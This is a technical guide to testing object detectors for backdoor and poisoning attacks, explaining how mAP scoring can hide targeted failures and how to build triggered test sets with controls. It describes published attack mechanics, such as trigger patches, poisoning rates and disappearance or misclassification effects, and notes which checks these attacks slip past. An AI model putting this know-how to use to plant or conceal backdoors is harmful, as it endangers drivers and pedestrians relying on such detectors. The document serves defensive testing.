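# How to test object detectors for targeted backdoor and poisoning attacks

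## How object detectors are scored and what a planted backdoor does

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds objects in an image and gives each one a rectangular box, a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and factory inspection lines use object detectors. The teams that deploy them often train on public images or start from a model that someone else trained. An attacker who tampers with those images or that model can plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that occurs only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is in view. The detector may then miss a pedestrian or report one on an empty road. To measure such failures, testers start from the ordinary rules for deciding whether a detection is correct.

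### From boxes to hits and misses

A detector first generates far more candidate boxes than the image has objects, sometimes tens of thousands, as Zeng, Duan and colleagues note in *ODPure* (2026). Two filters then reduce the number. A confidence threshold discards boxes with low scores. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates, which could otherwise cause one car to be reported as a dozen. It keeps the most confident box, deletes other boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next most confident remaining box until none are left to check.

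Some recent detectors can skip NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a detector with two output branches. One produces at most 300 final boxes per image without NMS, and the other uses NMS and is usually slightly more accurate. The two branches can give different boxes for the same image, so a tester should score the one that will run in the product.

Evaluators use intersection over union (IoU) to decide whether a predicted box is in the right place. IoU is the area the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 together, so their IoU is 0.67. An offset of a third of the width lowers the IoU to 0.5, the loosest threshold in common use.

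A detection counts as correct when its IoU with a labelled object reaches the threshold and the classes agree. The scoring code for COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, matches detections to objects separately for each class in each image (Dollar and Lin, 2015, *Microsoft COCO Toolbox*). It sorts the detections by confidence and matches each in turn to the object it overlaps most, excluding objects that are already matched. A detection with a match is a true positive. One without a match is a false positive, even if it closely overlaps a car that was already matched to a more confident detection. A labelled object left unmatched is a miss, or false negative.

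Because scoring pairs predicted boxes with ground-truth boxes one class at a time, a perfectly placed box with the wrong class produces two errors. If the detector labels a car as a person, this counts as a miss for the car class and a false positive for the person class. The two tallies don't link these errors, so a tester who wants to know which class was mistaken for which has to match boxes across classes as well.

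### Average precision, worked through

Suppose a test set contains five labelled cars and the detector outputs six car boxes. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the five cars found so far. Going down the list from the most confident box gives this:

| Rank | Confidence | Outcome at IoU 0.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.20 |
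| 2 | 0.90 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | false positive | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | true positive | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.55 | false positive | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.40 | true positive | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision rises and falls as the list goes on, so the usual procedure first smooths it by taking, at each level of recall, the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. Here that gives a precision of 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, 0.75 up to 0.6, 0.67 up to 0.8, and zero beyond that, because the detector never finds the fifth car. The area is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.68.

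Scoring tools differ in how they measure that area. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) notes that the older PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark sampled the curve at 11 points, while COCO samples it at 101. For the list above, 11 points give 0.71 and 101 points give 0.69. A difference of 0.02 between two reports may therefore come from the software alone, so a tester should use the same tool to score the suspect detector and any reference model (a comparable detector believed to be untampered).

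Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Many attack papers report mAP@0.5, which uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. The stricter COCO convention averages over recall levels, classes and IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 (*Probabilistic Object Detection*, 2018). Suppose the fourth box in the table has an IoU of 0.62 with its car and the other correct boxes fit tightly. At a threshold of 0.75, that box becomes a false positive, its car becomes a miss, and AP falls from 0.68 to 0.50.

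The COCO code also leaves a class out of the mean if the test set has no labelled objects of that class. This matters for security testing because if a detector falsely detects pedestrians in a test set of empty motorways and lorries, its mAP does not change.

AP also doesn't show which confidence threshold the deployed system should use, which *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* lists as one of AP's weaknesses. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table finds three of the five cars and raises two false alarms. With 0.75, it finds two and raises one. Its AP is 0.68 either way. The threshold matters because an attack can work by lowering a score. If the score of a pedestrian's box drops from 0.9 to 0.3, a car with a threshold of 0.5 will ignore it, yet the box can still add to the AP. Attack success is therefore best measured at the product's threshold.

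### Poisoning, with and without a trigger

Poisoning means tampering with training to change what a model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), divides poisoning by purpose. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, and ordinary performance metrics usually expose it. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few inputs the attacker picked in advance. Subpopulation poisoning extends this to a group of inputs that share some features. Backdoor poisoning makes the failure depend on a trigger, so the attacker has to tamper with the training data and later get the trigger into the picture when the model is used.

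Detector failures that need a trigger require different tests from failures that do not. A detector that poisoning has made bad at finding cyclists misses them on every street, even with nothing unusual on the bicycle. A clean test set, in which the images have correct labels and no trigger, can reveal this if it contains enough cyclists and the tester checks the cyclist AP separately. If the detector misses only cyclists seen from behind at dusk, the test set needs enough of those. Searching for triggers does not help in either case, because neither failure depends on one.

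A backdoored detector can find cyclists as well as any other model but fail to find one who wears a jacket with a certain patch. Testing on clean images won't reveal this fault, however many are used, unless some happen to contain the patch.

Attackers also differ in what they control. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the first paper to set out backdoor effects for detectors systematically, assumes an attacker who publishes a tampered dataset but does not control training. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who runs the training, as can happen when a company outsources it or downloads a finished model. Its method leaves every label correct. NIST also describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters images but cannot change their labels. Wrong labels are therefore a useful warning sign of poisoning, but their absence is only weak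 evidence that a detector is safe.

### What a triggered detector does

A backdoor in an image classifier can do little more than change the one label it gives each picture. A detector outputs many labels per picture, each with a position and a size, and a backdoor can change any of these. Chan and colleagues defined four effects: misclassification of the object next to the trigger, misclassification of every object in the image, object disappearance and object generation. Later work, notably by Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) in *ShrinkBox* and by Zhang and colleagues, added attacks on box size and on the whole scene. The last column below assumes that the tester scores the triggered images against the correct labels.

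| Effect | Names in the literature | Road scene | Errors in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification of one object | RMA, OMA | A car with a sticker on its door comes out as a person | A miss for the car class, a false positive for the person class |
| Misclassification of all objects | GMA | A pattern in one corner of the view turns every vehicle into a person, and the car brakes | The same pair of errors for each vehicle |
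| Disappearance | ODA | A pedestrian carrying a patterned bag gets no box | A miss |
| Generation | OGA | A small mark on an empty motorway comes out as a person | A false positive |
| Box displacement | ShrinkBox | The car ahead gets too small a box and seems farther away | None at a loose IoU threshold; a miss and a false positive at a strict one |
| Scene-level flood | SPONGE | A basketball by the kerb fills the frame with false boxes | Many false positives |
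| Scene-level blindness | BLINDING | With the same ball in view, no car or pedestrian gets a box | A miss for every object |

*BadDet+* (2026) identifies misclassification of one object and disappearance as the two most prominent threats, so a tester with little time would sensibly start with them. Chan and colleagues use "target class" for the class that vanishes in a disappearance attack, but also for the class that the detector wrongly reports in a misclassification attack. It is clearer to call the true class of the affected objects the "source class" and keep "target class" for the wrongly reported class. A disappearance attack then has a source class but no target class.

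The distance between the trigger and the error also varies. In the single-object attacks of Chan and colleagues, the error occurs at the trigger, so a tester can inspect the object that carries it. Their global misclassification attack puts one trigger in the corner of the image and changes objects far from it. Scene-level attacks also change objects far from the trigger. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to work with the trigger anywhere in view, and the tester has to check every labelled object in the frame.

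Standard scoring handles box displacement worse than any other backdoor effect. Shahzad and colleagues studied a collision-warning system that estimates the distance to a car from the size of its box, so a smaller box makes the car seem farther away. With the trigger on the cars, the average distance error rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. The researchers found little change in mAP at moderate and higher poisoning rates, but they scored the detector against labels they had shrunk in the same way. Scoring against correct labels can reveal the shrinkage, depending on the IoU threshold. In one of their examples, the box lost 34 percent of its area. If the smaller box lies wholly inside the correct one, their IoU is 0.66, which passes at mAP@0.5 but fails six of the ten COCO thresholds. A tester whose product depends on box size should compare box heights directly or, better still, the resulting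 distance estimates.

Scene-level attacks are much easier to notice once the trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues report a drop of about 99.9 percent in the performance of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on PASCAL VOC images. Their flooding attack, SPONGE, also slows the processing of each frame because NMS has to compare all the extra boxes with one another. In a moving car, a late detection can be as bad as none. AP does not measure processing time, and the COCO code keeps only the 100 most confident boxes per class in each image, so it helps to log the raw number of boxes and the time per frame alongside the accuracy score.

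*DETOUR* (2026), in its survey of earlier attacks, describes AnywhereDoor, in which a single trigger, placed anywhere, can cause either misclassification or disappearance, at the attacker's choice. A test for only one effect may miss such a backdoor, so it makes sense to save every predicted box from every triggered run and count all the effects from the same output.

### What the tester has to work with

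The choice of tests depends largely on what the tester holds: a trigger, only the model, or the model together with its training data.

A tester can measure a backdoor most directly when the trigger is known or suspected, for example because investigators found an odd sticker after an incident or because the tester planted the backdoor to try out a defence. The tester adds the trigger to correctly labelled images, runs the detector, and records for each object whether the attack worked and which class the detector predicted. Interpreting these results requires two comparisons. The first uses a control patch, a harmless pattern of the same size in the same position, to measure how many objects the detector loses merely because they are partly covered. The second runs an untampered detector on the same images to see whether it also fails. Chan and colleagues ran this second check for disappearance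 attacks and found success rates below 5 percent. The tester can also print the trigger or obtain the object and film it on a real road. These tests give a failure rate for one trigger but provide little information about any others the model may contain.

More often the tester has only the model. TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, concentrated on this case because organisations often acquire models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how they were trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the model's parameters. It is fast, and works best on smaller models when the tester has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a pattern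 that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

Both approaches normally need access to the model's internals. A tester who rents a detector as an online service may only be able to submit images and read the boxes, which is the access Zeng and colleagues assume for their defence. That tester can still score each class on clean images, try guessed triggers, and screen incoming images for suspicious behaviour. The tester cannot analyse the weights or use a scanner that reads predictions before NMS, such as the one in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026).

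Test results from a model alone are hard to interpret, whether they are clean or positive. The same 2026 paper finds that ODSCAN, an earlier trigger-inversion tool for detectors, fails when an attack has no fixed pair of source and target class. A scene-level attack may have no such pair, so a clean ODSCAN result is weak evidence that a model is free of one. A positive result does not prove sabotage, because Reese and colleagues found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data without any attacker, such as a link between cows and grass. A pattern that reliably fools the detector is still a safety problem, whether or not someone planted it.

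A tester who also has the training data can run everything above and search the data for poison. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists delivered datasets, along with delivered models, among the things a defender may have to judge, often with few trusted clean images for comparison. One kind of check looks through the labels for objects without boxes, boxes around nothing and classes that contradict the picture. Shahzad and colleagues argue that this check would quickly expose the four attacks of Chan and colleagues, and they designed their slightly smaller boxes to evade it. Another kind looks for images whose internal representations in the model differ from the rest. NIST reports that such methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. The tester can also train a fresh reference model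 on whatever part of the data seems trustworthy.

Clean data does not show that a model trained by someone else is free of backdoors. An attacker who controls the training run, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, can leave the delivered dataset clean, and the supplier may not have handed over the data it actually used. The data can still reveal a suspected trigger if the same small pattern keeps appearing beside wrong or missing labels. Trigger inversion may also yield a candidate pattern. In either case, the tester can add the pattern to clean images and measure how often it works.

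## Why a good average score can hide a targeted failure

A backdoor that makes a detector miss pedestrians wearing a certain patch affects one class, in a few images. The mAP can stay high because the clean test set lacks the trigger, the affected class is only one of many in the average, or few of the test objects carry the trigger. AP also depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, so some wrong boxes lower it only slightly or not at all. Each of these problems needs its own remedy. For example, if the trigger is added to the test images, averaging over classes can still hide the failure.

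### The clean test set lacks the trigger

Some backdoors barely change the score on clean images. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) put a small white patch on some of the objects in COCO's training images and shrank those objects' labelled boxes to zero size. Faster R-CNN trained on this data had a clean mAP of 36.9, compared with 37.4 when trained on untampered data. When the objects in the test images had the patch, the backdoored detector's mAP was 10.6, compared with 35.2 for the detector trained on untampered data.

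Other attacks do more damage to the clean score. *DETOUR* tested several earlier attacks on DETR, another common detector, and found average drops in clean mAP of about 4 to 5 percent. A drop that large is a reason to look closer, but only if the tester knows what the detector should have scored, and ordinary variation makes that hard to know. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, trained one small detector five times on the same photographs of diseased vines, changing only the random seed. The mAP at an IoU of 0.5 had a standard deviation of 0.69 points. Scoring one trained model with two different tools gave results 0.9 points apart.

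Large datasets give steadier scores. *Order Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points on COCO, though from just three seeds per detector. A half-point gap on COCO is probably more than chance, but a difference in detector design can easily explain it, since the four baseline detectors in the same comparison scored between 47.6 and 52.5.

A backdoored model can even look like an improvement. Raj and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, planted backdoors in Grounding DINO, which detects whatever classes a text prompt names, while adapting it to small specialised datasets, as a contractor might. On vehicle photographs, the backdoored model had a clean mAP of 64.9, up from 61.5 before the adaptation, so a customer would see a gain. Its score was between those of honest adaptations of the same model, which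 scored 64.0 and 66.8, depending on the method.

### One class among twenty or eighty

Even if the tester has the trigger and adds it to the test images, an attack on one class may lower mAP only slightly. mAP gives every class equal weight, so if the other classes' APs stay the same, a drop in one class's AP lowers mAP by that drop divided by the number of classes. COCO has 80 classes, so a detector with a person AP of 56.8 would lose about 0.7 points of mAP if it missed every person.

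Chan and colleagues' 2022 disappearance attack closely follows this arithmetic. They poisoned 20 percent of the training images so that the detector would miss any person carrying a 29-by-29-pixel chessboard pattern. They then put the pattern on every person in the test images and scored the detections against the correct labels. The test used PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, and YOLOv3, an older detector that finds and classifies objects in a single pass.

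| Detector and dataset | Person AP, clean to triggered | AP drop divided by number of classes | mAP, clean to triggered | Measured mAP drop | Persons who vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 76.6 to 27.1 | 49.5 / 20 = 2.5 | 76.7 to 74.5 | 2.2 | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 56.8 to 11.2 | 45.6 / 80 = 0.6 | 36.9 to 36.1 | 0.8 | 80.0% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 76.8 to 51.0 | 25.8 / 20 = 1.3 | 78.2 to 77.0 | 1.2 | 55.3% |
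| YOLOv3, COCO | 75.3 to 32.1 | 43.2 / 80 = 0.5 | 53.9 to 53.5 | 0.4 | 57.4% |

On COCO, Faster R-CNN failed to detect four out of five people, but its mAP fell by less than one point. The small differences between the calculated and measured drops in mAP come from rounding and slight changes in the other classes' scores.

The person AP is far more informative. In three of the four rows, its percentage drop was close to the percentage of people who vanished. The exception is YOLOv3 on VOC, where person AP fell by 34 percent although 55 percent of the people vanished. One likely reason is that Chan and colleagues counted a person as vanished when the box's confidence fell below 0.5, while AP also includes correct boxes with lower confidence.

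A mAP drop of two points on triggered images is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because a harmless patch can cause a similar drop. Luo and colleagues found that the patch alone lowered mAP by 2.2 points for an untampered Faster R-CNN and by 4.3 points for Sparse R-CNN, a related detector. They patched objects of every class, while Chan and colleagues patched only people, so the figures are similar in size but not directly comparable.

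The choice of labels can hide the failure, as in the box-shrinking experiment by Shahzad and colleagues. When Chan and colleagues scored the triggered VOC images against the attacker's labels, from which they had removed every person, the mAP of Faster R-CNN was 76.7, the same as on clean images. In their generation attack, the attacker's labels counted the phantom people as correct, and the person AP rose from 76.1 on clean images to 89.1 on triggered ones. A tester should therefore set the correct labels before adding the trigger, and should not accept triggered test sets from whoever supplied the model.

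Averaging over objects instead of classes changes which attacks the score hides. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars in the training data made the classifier mistake 95.7 percent of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent. Trucks made up about 3 percent of the data, and failure on one class can lower overall accuracy by no more than that class's share of the examples. For a detector, the share of all objects found would reveal an attack on people, the most common class in VOC, better than mAP does, but it would hide an attack on a rare class such as wheelchairs.

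When an attack affects many classes at once, its effect on the average score is no longer diluted. Chan and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN to report any object carrying the trigger as a person. When all objects of the other classes carried triggers, the model's COCO mAP fell from 36.1 to 5.3. A small drop in mAP on triggered images therefore rules out a reliable attack of this kind across many classes, but not one aimed at a single class.

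### Few objects carry the trigger

Chan and colleagues put the trigger on every person in the test set, which makes the effect as large as possible. Hardly anyone in ordinary street footage would carry it, though some triggers could appear there by accident. For example, *BadDet+* mentions earlier attacks in which the detector misses a person wearing a particular T-shirt.

Suppose a test set contains 2,000 pedestrians, of whom 20 wear the shirt. The detector misses 10 percent of ordinary pedestrians and 90 percent of the wearers, so it misses 198 + 18 = 216 people, compared with about 200 if the shirt had no effect. Its recall for pedestrians is 89.2 percent instead of 90. If AP for pedestrians falls by about the same amount, the mAP over 20 classes falls by only about 0.04 points. But the detector misses 18 of the 20 wearers, when the tester would expect it to miss two.

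The rise in the overall miss rate equals the share of objects with the trigger multiplied by the increase in the miss rate among those objects. Here that is 1 percent times 80 points, or 0.8 points. The same dilution occurs if a tester mixes a few hundred triggered images into a clean test set of many thousands, so the two sets need separate scores. It also occurs if the backdoor works only on some of the triggered objects, such as those close to the camera. Similarly, in Wang's grape experiments, which involved no attack, raising the image resolution clearly improved the AP for small objects but did not significantly change the overall mAP.

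### Wrong boxes that cost little or nothing

AP depends on the order of the boxes, so the same mistake can lower it by different amounts at different ranks. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ten objects and ten predictions, nine of them correct. The AP is 0.81 if the false box has the highest confidence and 0.90 if it has the lowest. The AP would also be 0.90 if the detector had never output the false box. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) notes more generally that false boxes ranked below the last correct one leave AP unchanged.

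This matters most for generation attacks. For example, a detector might find 900 of the 1,000 people in a test set, all with a confidence above 0.7, and also report 50 phantom people at triggers with a confidence of 0.6. The person AP is 0.90 with or without the phantoms, yet a car that acts on every box above 0.5 would brake for all 50. If the phantoms instead had the highest confidence, precision would reach only 900 / 950 and the AP would fall to 0.85. Averaged over 80 classes, even that drop lowers mAP by just 0.06 percentage points.

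The phantoms in Chan and colleagues' experiments had an average confidence above 0.95, so they would count against the person AP if the tester used correct labels. A weaker attack might produce boxes that are confident enough for the product to act on but rank too low to affect the AP. Jena and colleagues found that a gentler method of removing duplicates added five correct predictions and 286 false ones, with no penalty in AP. Their work concerns instance segmentation, in which a model outlines each object pixel by pixel, but it uses the same AP. The simplest safeguard is to count false boxes above the product's confidence threshold.

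AP also stays the same if every confidence score falls but the order does not change. This may explain a strange result in Raj and Arora's paper. They tried to make buses disappear by tuning only the text side of Grounding DINO. Every triggered bus vanished at a confidence threshold of 0.5, yet the bus AP was 78.57 on both clean and triggered images, about the same as before the tuning. Raj and Arora warn that a perfect success rate can come from a model that suppresses a class whether or not the trigger is there. They expect such suppression to lower the clean AP as well. Clean AP did fall on their aerial photographs, from 25.1 to 17.5, but not on the buses. The bus figures would fit a model that still ranks its bus boxes well but gives nearly all of them a confidence below 0.5. Such a model would miss nearly every bus at that threshold, with or without a trigger. Neither AP nor the success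 rate on triggered images would reveal this alone, but counting the buses found above the threshold on clean images would.

### When mAP collapses but the objects are still there

Conversely, a very low mAP on triggered images can make an attack look more effective than it is. Luo and colleagues' attack, UBA, aims to make objects of any class vanish, and they judged its success by mAP. In 2026, *BadDet+* repeated the attack on COCO with three detectors and also counted how many triggered objects no longer had a box of the correct class at an IoU of 0.5.

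| Detector | mAP on triggered images | Objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35% |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65% |
| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88% |

All three mAP values suggest that the detectors missed nearly every object, but only DINO did. Faster R-CNN still found more than half of the objects. If it had output only those correct boxes, its AP at an IoU of 0.5 would have been around 55.

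*BadDet+* attributes much of the gap to duplicate boxes and to phantom boxes close to the objects, which are probably a side effect of training on boxes with zero width and height. Enough false boxes can lower the AP this far. If a detector finds 55 percent of the objects but only one in ten of its boxes is correct at every point in the confidence ranking, its AP is between 5 and 6.

A variant of the attack supports this explanation. It deletes the boxes of triggered training objects instead of shrinking them to zero size. On Faster R-CNN, 39.65 percent of objects disappeared under this variant, not much less than under the original attack. But the clean mAP was 36.55, close to the 37.0 of an untampered detector and well above the 20.41 of the original attack. The zero-size boxes evidently did a lot of damage that had little to do with making objects disappear.

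The clean score of 20.41 also means that the detector already performed poorly without a trigger, so the trigger caused only part of the fall to 3.75. Luo and colleagues measured a clean mAP of 36.9 for their own version, so the attack does not always harm clean performance this much.

Differences in scoring add to the gap. The mAP includes stricter IoU thresholds than the 0.5 used for the table's right-hand column. UBA's original test also put a trigger on every object at once, while *BadDet+* triggered one object at a time when counting disappearances.

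When mAP collapses, a tester can separate these causes by checking recall and the number of boxes per image. If the detector misses objects, recall falls and the number of boxes usually does too. If it adds duplicate or phantom boxes, the number of boxes rises and recall may not fall. The distinction matters in a car, which will probably still brake if its detector reports three overlapping pedestrians but will not if it reports none.

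### What the AP of each class can reveal on clean images

Reporting AP separately for each class keeps one class's failure from being averaged across 20 or 80 classes. On clean images, this helps reveal poisoning that needs no trigger. In *AutoDetect*, a study of military object detectors, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) argue that extensive testing would expose a class that fails completely without a trigger, so they concentrated on attacks that use a patch.

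Wang's grape experiment was not an attack, but it shows how clearly per-class AP can reveal a failure in one class. The training labels for one disease mostly had boxes around whole leaves, while those for the other five diseases marked individual spots. When Wang shrank the boxes for that disease and retrained the detector, AP for the disease fell from 0.76 to 0.46. AP for the other five changed no more than it did between random seeds. A drop of that size lowers mAP by 5 points with six classes, but would lower it by only 0.4 points with 80.

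Partial damage is harder to recognise, because the AP of a single class is calculated from fewer objects than the mAP and varies more between training runs. In Wang's five runs, the standard deviation of a class's AP was between 1.0 and 5.6 percent of its value, depending on the class. For the class with the fewest test objects, 117, the gap between the best and worst runs was 15.5 percent. A cyclist AP that is 5 percent below that of a reference model may therefore be due to normal variation between training runs.

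A high AP can also hide errors on images unlike those in the test set. Before Wang changed the boxes, the disease with the whole-leaf labels had the highest AP of the six. Wang then ran the detector on 5,156 photographs of other crops, with no grapes in them. It output 12,221 false boxes, 65.7 percent of them for that disease. After the change, the AP was much lower, but the number of false boxes on these photographs also fell by 66 percent. To find which classes a detector tends to report falsely, a tester needs images that do not contain those classes.

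A dormant backdoor can leave the clean AP of its own source class looking normal. In another experiment on VOC, Chan and colleagues made sheep disappear from a detector's output after poisoning only about 1 percent of the training images. The sheep AP on clean images was an unremarkable 81.9. With the trigger on the sheep, 37.2 percent of them disappeared and the AP fell to 58.2. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* found traces of scene-level backdoors on clean images, in the mix of classes among a detector's raw candidate boxes, but AP does not measure that mix. To expose the sheep backdoor with AP, the tester has to score the same images with and without the trigger.

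## Building a test set that contains the trigger

Adding the trigger to test images reveals a backdoor only if the trigger is on the right objects, at a size and in a position that the detector has learned to respond to. Otherwise, even a badly compromised detector can appear normal. The tester should therefore write down what the suspected backdoor does before making any images, then design the test set to test that hypothesis.

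### Writing the hypothesis

In an invented example, a supplier delivers a road detector with ten classes: car, lorry, bus, motorcycle, bicycle, person, traffic light, stop sign, speed-limit sign and warning sign. The customer then finds a few training photographs in which a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it is labelled "speed-limit sign".

The company and its detector are made up, but the attack is real. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted this backdoor in a Faster R-CNN trained on US traffic signs. The detector then classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues use the same attack to explain what the TrojAI programme was set up to combat.

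The customer's hypothesis has six entries:

| Entry | Stop-sign example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Effect | Misclassification |
| Source class | Stop sign |
| Target class | Speed-limit sign |
| Trigger | A yellow square about a tenth as wide as the sign |
| Reach | Only the sign that carries the square |
| Conditions | The square has to be yellow and can be anywhere on the sign |

Some effects need fewer entries. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, the documentation of a software toolkit that reproduces the four attacks of Chan and colleagues, lists what each one requires. Misclassifying one object requires a target class and usually a source class, though the user can leave the source class unspecified to attack every class. Misclassifying the whole image requires only a target class, and making an object disappear requires only a source class. Generating a phantom object requires a target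 class and a size for its box, because there is no real object to set the size.

TrojAI's object-detection rounds give a good idea of how varied the entries can be. The organisers planted the backdoors themselves, so that contestants could practise telling tampered models from clean ones, and they recorded the settings. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* contains 144 detectors trained on COCO, half of them poisoned. A later round, NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, used invented traffic signs pasted into road scenes, as well as aerial photographs. It had four kinds of trigger:

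| TrojAI's name | What the trigger does |
|---|---|
| Misclassification | Changes the label of a box to the target class |
| Evasion | Deletes a box |
| Localization | Moves a box up, down, left or right by the box's own size |
| Injection | Adds a box around the trigger |

A trigger's reach can be local or global. A local trigger affects only the object it is on, while a global one affects every object of the source class in the image. Reese and colleagues show a local evasion trigger on one zebra in a herd, where the detector misses that zebra but finds all the others. They usually put local triggers on the object they affect, but a global trigger can also be in the background, far from anything it affects.

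In the 2023 TrojAI round, a trigger might also work only on a certain part of the object, or only in the right colour, texture or shape. For example, a red square could work where a red triangle did not. The same shape could also produce different wrong classes on different parts of a sign. Reese and colleagues also used photo filters as triggers instead of patches, changing the colours of the whole image, for example to sepia. Some of their image models had as many as four triggers, so confirming one trigger does not rule out others.

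NIST also included "spurious" triggers, which should have no effect. These were either real triggers in an invalid configuration, such as the wrong colour, or triggers added to images for a clean model. A tester can do the same. If the hypothesis about the stop signs is right, neither a blue square on a stop sign nor a yellow square on a lorry should have any effect.

Often the tester knows only part of the hypothesis. Investigators might find a strange sticker at the scene of an accident without knowing which classes it affects. Then it makes sense to put the sticker on objects of every class and use the resulting errors to identify the source and target classes. Guessing which triggers an attacker would consider sensible is less useful. *BadDet+* trained separate detectors with blue, green, red, yellow and multi-coloured squares on traffic signs, and every colour worked. For disappearance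 attacks on the detector FCOS, success rates ranged from 83.68 percent for blue to 96.27 percent for green and yellow.

### Three versions of each image

The tester makes three versions of each test image: plain, with a control patch, and with the trigger. The difference between the plain and control versions shows the effect of covering part of the object, and the difference between the control and trigger versions shows how much more harm the trigger's pattern does.

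Covering part of an object can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy even when the detector has no backdoor. When Gu and colleagues tested an untampered Faster R-CNN on signs with their yellow-square trigger, its average accuracy fell from 90.0 to 82.0 percent, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 72.6 percent. A tester who compared only plain and triggered images might have wrongly attributed that drop of almost 16 points to a backdoor.

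In other experiments the harm was smaller but still worth measuring. In Chan and colleagues' sheep experiment, the trigger hid 4.7 percent of the sheep from an untampered detector, so about one in eight of the disappearances from the backdoored detector might have happened without a backdoor. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) reports the same check on four untampered detectors. Between 1.6 and 6.6 percent of objects disappeared, even though all the objects tested were much larger than the trigger.

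All these researchers measured the effect of occlusion by running an untampered reference model on images containing the trigger. A control patch measures this effect in the suspect detector, which may be more or less sensitive to covered objects than the reference model. But a control patch that looks too much like the trigger could activate the backdoor. If the road detector has learned to respond to any bright square, a blue control square will cause the same errors as the yellow one, and the detector will appear to have no backdoor. Running the reference model on the same images guards against this mistake, because it should detect objects well with either square present.

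Using two control patches also helps. A dull grey square is unlikely to activate the backdoor, so it gives a cleaner measure of the effect of occlusion. A blue square tests whether the colour matters. For a patterned trigger such as a chessboard, the tester can shuffle the tiles, which keeps the colours and contrast but destroys the pattern. For a photo filter, the tester can use a different filter of similar strength as the control.

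The trigger may also resemble a feature that the detector legitimately learned to associate with another class. Most US warning signs are yellow, so an untampered detector might mistake a stop sign with a large yellow square for a warning sign. Tests with grey or blue patches would not reveal this, but running the reference model on the images with the yellow square would.

The three versions should differ only in the patch. If the tester saves only the patched images as new JPEG files, those images are compressed one more time than the plain ones. Saving all the images in a lossless format avoids this. The tester should also quickly check the plain images for objects that already look like the trigger.

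Testers should record the size of the patch after the detector has resized the image. The version of YOLOv3 that Chan and colleagues used takes images 416 pixels wide, so a 29-pixel patch on a photograph 1,280 pixels wide would shrink to about 9 pixels. Opacity also matters. Chan and colleagues blended their triggers half and half with the image underneath, while Cheng and colleagues normally replaced the pixels completely, which imitates a sticker better.

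### Correct labels and the attacker's labels

All three versions keep the correct labels, since a stop sign with a sticky note on it is still a stop sign. A second set of labels that gives the output the attacker wants can help distinguish the intended failure from a general breakdown.

Chan and colleagues' attack makes a detector label triggered objects as people. On triggered VOC images, the attacked Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 29.1 when scored against the correct labels and 80.3 against the attacker's labels. If the patches had merely confused the detector, it would have scored badly against both. Armory also calculates average precision against both sets of labels.

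The second set is especially useful for TrojAI's localization triggers. If a box moves sideways by its own width, it no longer overlaps the object. Scoring it against the correct labels gives a miss and a false positive, the same errors as when an object disappears and an unrelated false box appears elsewhere. The tester can tell these cases apart by checking whether the false box is where the moved box should be.

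To test for a generation attack, the tester has to record where the phantom should appear, because the correct labels contain nothing at that spot. Chan and colleagues had planted the backdoor themselves, so they knew to expect a person's box of 30 by 60 pixels, centred on the trigger. A tester who has to guess the size could miss larger or smaller phantoms, so it is safer to look for any new box of the target class around the trigger. Cheng and colleagues used a similar rule, and put triggers only where the same detector had found nothing in the image without the trigger, so that they wouldn't count existing boxes as phantoms.

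The second set adds little for disappearance attacks. The attacker's labels contain no objects of the source class, so that class's AP can't be calculated.

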